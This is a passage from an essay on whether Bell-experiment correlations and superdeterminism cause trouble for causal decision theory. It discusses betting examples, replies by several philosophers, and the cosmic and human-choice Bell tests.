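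1. Neither device influences the other, so a follower of CDT should treat the chances of their answers as independent.
2. The devices always agree when they are on the same setting. Two independent answers can be certain to agree only if each is itself certain.
3. So each setting has a definite answer, which both devices share.
4. There are three settings and only two possible answers, so at least two settings must share an answer. The probabilities of a match for the three pairs of settings therefore add up to at least 1.
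5. At least one pair then has a probability of 1/3 or more. For that pair, a bet on "same" is worth at least $0.67 and a bet on "different" at most $0.67.

In the real experiment, the three probabilities add up to only 3/4, so the fourth step is a Bell inequality that quantum mechanics violates.

Ahmed and Caulton list eight hypotheses about what explains the correlations, and claim that CDT gives bad advice under three of them. Under each of the three, no causal connection explains some crucial correlation, which may be between the settings and the particles, between the two results, or between one device's setting and the other's result. They argue that any credence above zero in one of the three is enough to cause trouble for CDT, but concede that their argument doesn't work if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true.

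### Which chances a causal theorist should use

Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper (2017), in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, reply that CDT and EDT recommend the same bets here. Under CDT, a person's probabilities for what would happen if she performed an act should match the objective chances, and decades of experiments show that quantum mechanics predicts those chances correctly. She should therefore be 25 percent confident that the answers would match if she set the switches to 1 and 2, whatever she thinks explains the figure. Koberinski and colleagues regard talk of causes in CDT as a stand-in for talk of physical dependence, and some of that dependence may turn out not to be causal.

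They also point out that step 1 contradicts the hypotheses it is meant to apply to. Someone who believes the two results are acausally correlated denies that their chances are independent. If she accepted independence, she would bet against quantum mechanics under EDT too.

Schwarz independently makes a similar reply, and doubts that any coherent notion of chance measures only causal influence. Suppose the experiment is over, with both switches on setting 3, and someone who hasn't seen the result can buy the bet on a match. Buying it doesn't influence the result, but it would be odd to conclude that the chance of a match is only 1/2 when the devices are already displaying the same answer.

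Ahmed and Caulton anticipated part of this reply. They say the chances relevant to CDT may vary from run to run and need not match long-run frequencies. Likewise, in Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast correlates with the player's choice over many rounds, although the choice makes no difference to the forecast in any single round. Koberinski and colleagues answer that Bell's theorem already allows for such variation. If the chances obey a Bell inequality in every run, so does their average, provided the settings are independent of whatever varies.

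This defence seems right when the correlation is between the two results. In *Taming Entanglement*, Price and Wharton (2025) describe one way such a correlation could arise without an ordinary cause. Selecting part of a population can create correlations that the whole population lacks. If a college admits only applicants who excel at either sport or mathematics, the two talents will tend to be negatively correlated among its students. Price and Wharton propose that preparing entangled particles similarly selects from a larger set of merely possible histories. They argue that because the selection comes at the start of the experiment, the resulting correlations support claims about what would have happened with other settings, as many versions of CDT require.

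But the last condition, that the settings are independent of whatever varies, restates the assumption of statistical independence. Koberinski and colleagues have a much weaker answer for someone who rejects that assumption.

### Superdeterminism

Superdeterminism keeps local causality and gives up statistical independence. On this view, the particles have hidden variables that determine their measurement results, nothing travels faster than light, and the experimenters' settings correlate with the hidden variables. Ordinary deterministic laws also determine which settings people choose, but they give no reason to expect those choices to correlate with the particles' hidden variables.

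*The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) explains that both superdeterministic and retrocausal theories give up statistical independence, so doing so isn't enough to make a theory superdeterministic. In *Lapsing Quickly into Fatalism*, Norsen and Price (2021) distinguish the two by how they explain the correlation between the measurement setting and the particle's earlier properties. In retrocausal theories the setting influences those properties, whereas superdeterministic theories trace both to a common cause in the past.

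Superdeterminism is attractive because it leaves room for a deeper theory that is both deterministic and compatible with relativity. The Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft has long argued that such a theory underlies quantum mechanics, and has modelled it on cellular automata, grids of cells that change state according to simple local rules. The physicists Sabine Hossenfelder and Tim Palmer defended superdeterminism more generally in *Rethinking Superdeterminism* (2019). *Aspects of Superdeterminism Made Intuitive* (2022) links recent interest in the idea to the long failure to unify quantum theory with general relativity, which has made some physicists more willing to question old assumptions.

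Most physicists reject superdeterminism because it seems to undermine experiments in general. Abner Shimony, Michael Horne and John Clauser objected in 1976 that "skepticism of this sort will essentially dismiss all results of scientific experimentation". If a hidden common cause can coordinate photons with a random number generator, perhaps another can make the coin tosses in a drug trial assign the drug to patients who were going to recover anyway and the placebo to the rest. We would then learn nothing about the drug from the trial. In Norsen and Price's dialogue, Price says this objection is entirely correct against a common cause in the past, but not against retrocausality, where experimenters can still set their instruments freely.

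A superdeterminist can reply that the correlations might exist only where quantum effects matter, and that randomised trials have a good record. That reply preserves the case for trusting medical trials, but the theory still looks contrived, because the same correlation has to appear whether a person, a computer or light from a distant star determines the settings. One way to produce it is to assume very unusual initial conditions for the universe. Palmer tries to avoid that assumption in *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* (2023) with a theory in which certain combinations of settings and hidden variables are impossible.

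Bell often described superdeterminism as a threat to free will. *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (2025) reports that many philosophers now disagree. They argue that anyone who thinks freedom is compatible with determinism should think the same of superdeterminism. But the paper argues that theories which exclude some combinations by law restrict people more than ordinary determinism does.

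### A choice as evidence about particles

If superdeterminism is true, Ahmed and Caulton's game becomes a genuine Newcomb problem, because the player's choice of settings is evidence about the particles but has no effect on them. Suppose that in each run, exactly one pair of settings shares an answer. The pair she chooses must match in 1/4 of runs to fit the observed 25 percent, and we can let each of the other two pairs match in 3/8 of runs. If she is equally likely to choose any pair, the probability that settings 1 and 2 match is 1/3 before she chooses and 1/4 given that she chooses them.

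At a probability of 1/3, the two original bets are worth the same, so let the prize for "same" be $2.10. For settings 1 and 2, the bets are then worth:

| | Bet on "same" | Bet on "different" |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, with the probability held at 1/3 | $0.70 | $0.67 |
| EDT, with the probability at 1/4 | $0.53 | $0.75 |

A follower of CDT bets on "same" and wins about 22 cents less per run, on average, than a follower of EDT. Being more confident about which settings she will choose doesn't help her, because the surer she is of choosing settings 1 and 2, the more attractive a bet on "same" becomes for another pair.

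Koberinski and colleagues object that a model like this assigns the particles a definite result for every setting, however anyone measures them, and that a theorem by Bell, Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker rules this out. But Price points out in the dialogue with Norsen that this theorem also assumes that the hidden variables are independent of the settings. The objection therefore has little force against someone who denies that assumption.

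The causal theorist has better replies. The two rules disagree only if the player chooses the settings and the bet in a single act. If she sets the switches first, the settings are part of her evidence when she bets, so even under CDT the probability of a match is 1/4 and she bets on "different".

She might also deny that the particles would have been the same if she had chosen other settings. Some superdeterminists think that a different choice would have meant a completely different set of photons. If so, the probability of a match changes to 1/4 when we suppose that she chooses settings 1 and 2, and CDT agrees with EDT. But this is a backtracking argument, which Lewis thought we should normally avoid. A two-boxer who accepts it here has to explain why the million wouldn't have been in the box if she had taken only one box.

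The tickle defence is less likely to help an evidentialist here than in the cosmology case. Cavalcanti notes that the hidden variables have to stay hidden, because people who knew them could send signals faster than light. The correlation is also supposed to persist when the player leaves the choice to a machine, so it can't depend on any particular urge, such as one she may notice towards settings 1 and 2.

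Superdeterminism is the nearest thing in physics to a theory that influences choosers. The player's choice is evidence about the particles in front of her but, unlike in the cosmology case, it isn't evidence that the theory is true, because the rival explanations predict the same statistics and none of them has to make her more likely to choose 1 and 2.

### Settings from quasars and volunteers

Experimenters can't test for every possible common cause, but they can limit how recently one could have acted. Rauch, Handsteiner and colleagues (2018), in *Cosmic Bell Test using Random Measurement Settings from High-Redshift Quasars*, used ancient light to choose the settings. On the island of La Palma, they sent entangled photons from a central source to two stations, each about 500 metres away in a different direction. At each station, a large telescope collected light from a different quasar,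 an extremely bright and distant galactic core. The colour of each arriving quasar photon determined the setting, with redder light giving one polarisation angle and bluer light another. Each setting was valid for at most a few millionths of a second, too short a time for a signal about it to reach the other station before the measurement there.

| | Age of the light at the two stations | Running time | Total (limit of 2) | Standard deviations above the limit |
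|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair of quasars | 7.78 and 12.21 billion years | 17 minutes | 2.65 | 9.3 |
| Second pair of quasars | 3.22 and 12.21 billion years | 12 minutes | 2.63 | 7.1 |

A local common cause of the first result must have acted at least 7.78 billion years ago, before the nearer quasar emitted its light. This rules out such a cause in 96 percent of the region of space and time that could have influenced the experiment. An earlier test with Milky Way stars reached back only about 600 years and ruled out about a hundred-thousandth of one percent.

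These limits assume that nothing selectively altered the quasar light on its way to Earth and that the detected photons were a fair sample. The remaining 4 percent also includes the early universe. The two quasars shared a common past until 13.15 billion years ago, less than 650 million years after the big bang, so an event before then could have influenced both quasars and the entangled photons. Rauch and colleagues suggest using the cosmic microwave background, or even neutrinos or gravitational waves from the early universe, to push the limit back further. But a superdeterminist can always attribute the correlation to the universe's initial conditions. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) treats hidden variables that date from the big bang as a possibility the experiments leave open. The tests also don't constrain retrocausal theories, in which the correlation doesn't come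 from the past.

Bell had suggested letting people choose the settings. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (Abellán, Acín and colleagues, 2018) describes the BIG Bell Test, in which about 100,000 volunteers played an online game, typing zeros and ones as unpredictably as they could. An algorithm tried to guess each digit, and players scored better when it failed. The volunteers produced 97,347,490 digits. On 30 November 2016, they supplied more than 1,000 per second for 12 hours to laboratories on five continents, which ran 13 experiments on photons, atoms and superconducting circuits.

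People are not very good at choosing randomly. About 52 percent of the digits were zeros, and players switched between zero and one 64 percent of the time. Bell's theorem allows such patterns as long as the choices are independent of the hidden variables. Most of the experiments clearly violated the limits they tested. In Vienna, the total was 2.639 with human choices and 2.643 with a machine's, a difference well within the margin of error.

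Hardy (2017), in *Proposal to use Humans to switch settings in a Bell experiment*, suggested that quantum mechanics might fail when human minds choose the settings. Hardy's design has 100 people at each end of a 100-kilometre experiment, wearing headsets that turn their brain activity into settings quickly enough to rule out signals between the ends. The volunteers in the BIG Bell Test typed far too slowly to rule out such signals. Abellán and colleagues relied instead on the argument that the same choices were unlikely to influence so many differently built experiments in the right way.

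Using volunteers can't exclude a common cause in the early universe either. Abellán and colleagues acknowledge that the choices and the measurements always share some of their past, so no arrangement in space and time can rule out a common influence. They conclude only that if human choices are free, some physical events are intrinsically random. *Certifying closed labs in device-independent tests of indefinite causality* (2026) makes the same point about any way of choosing settings. Experimenters can make hidden correlations implausible but can't prove that there are none, so they usually dismiss superdeterminism because accepting it would undermine scientific inference in general. Using volunteers is especially unhelpful for answering someone who takes the cosmology case seriously, because that case assumes that physics can influence what people choose.
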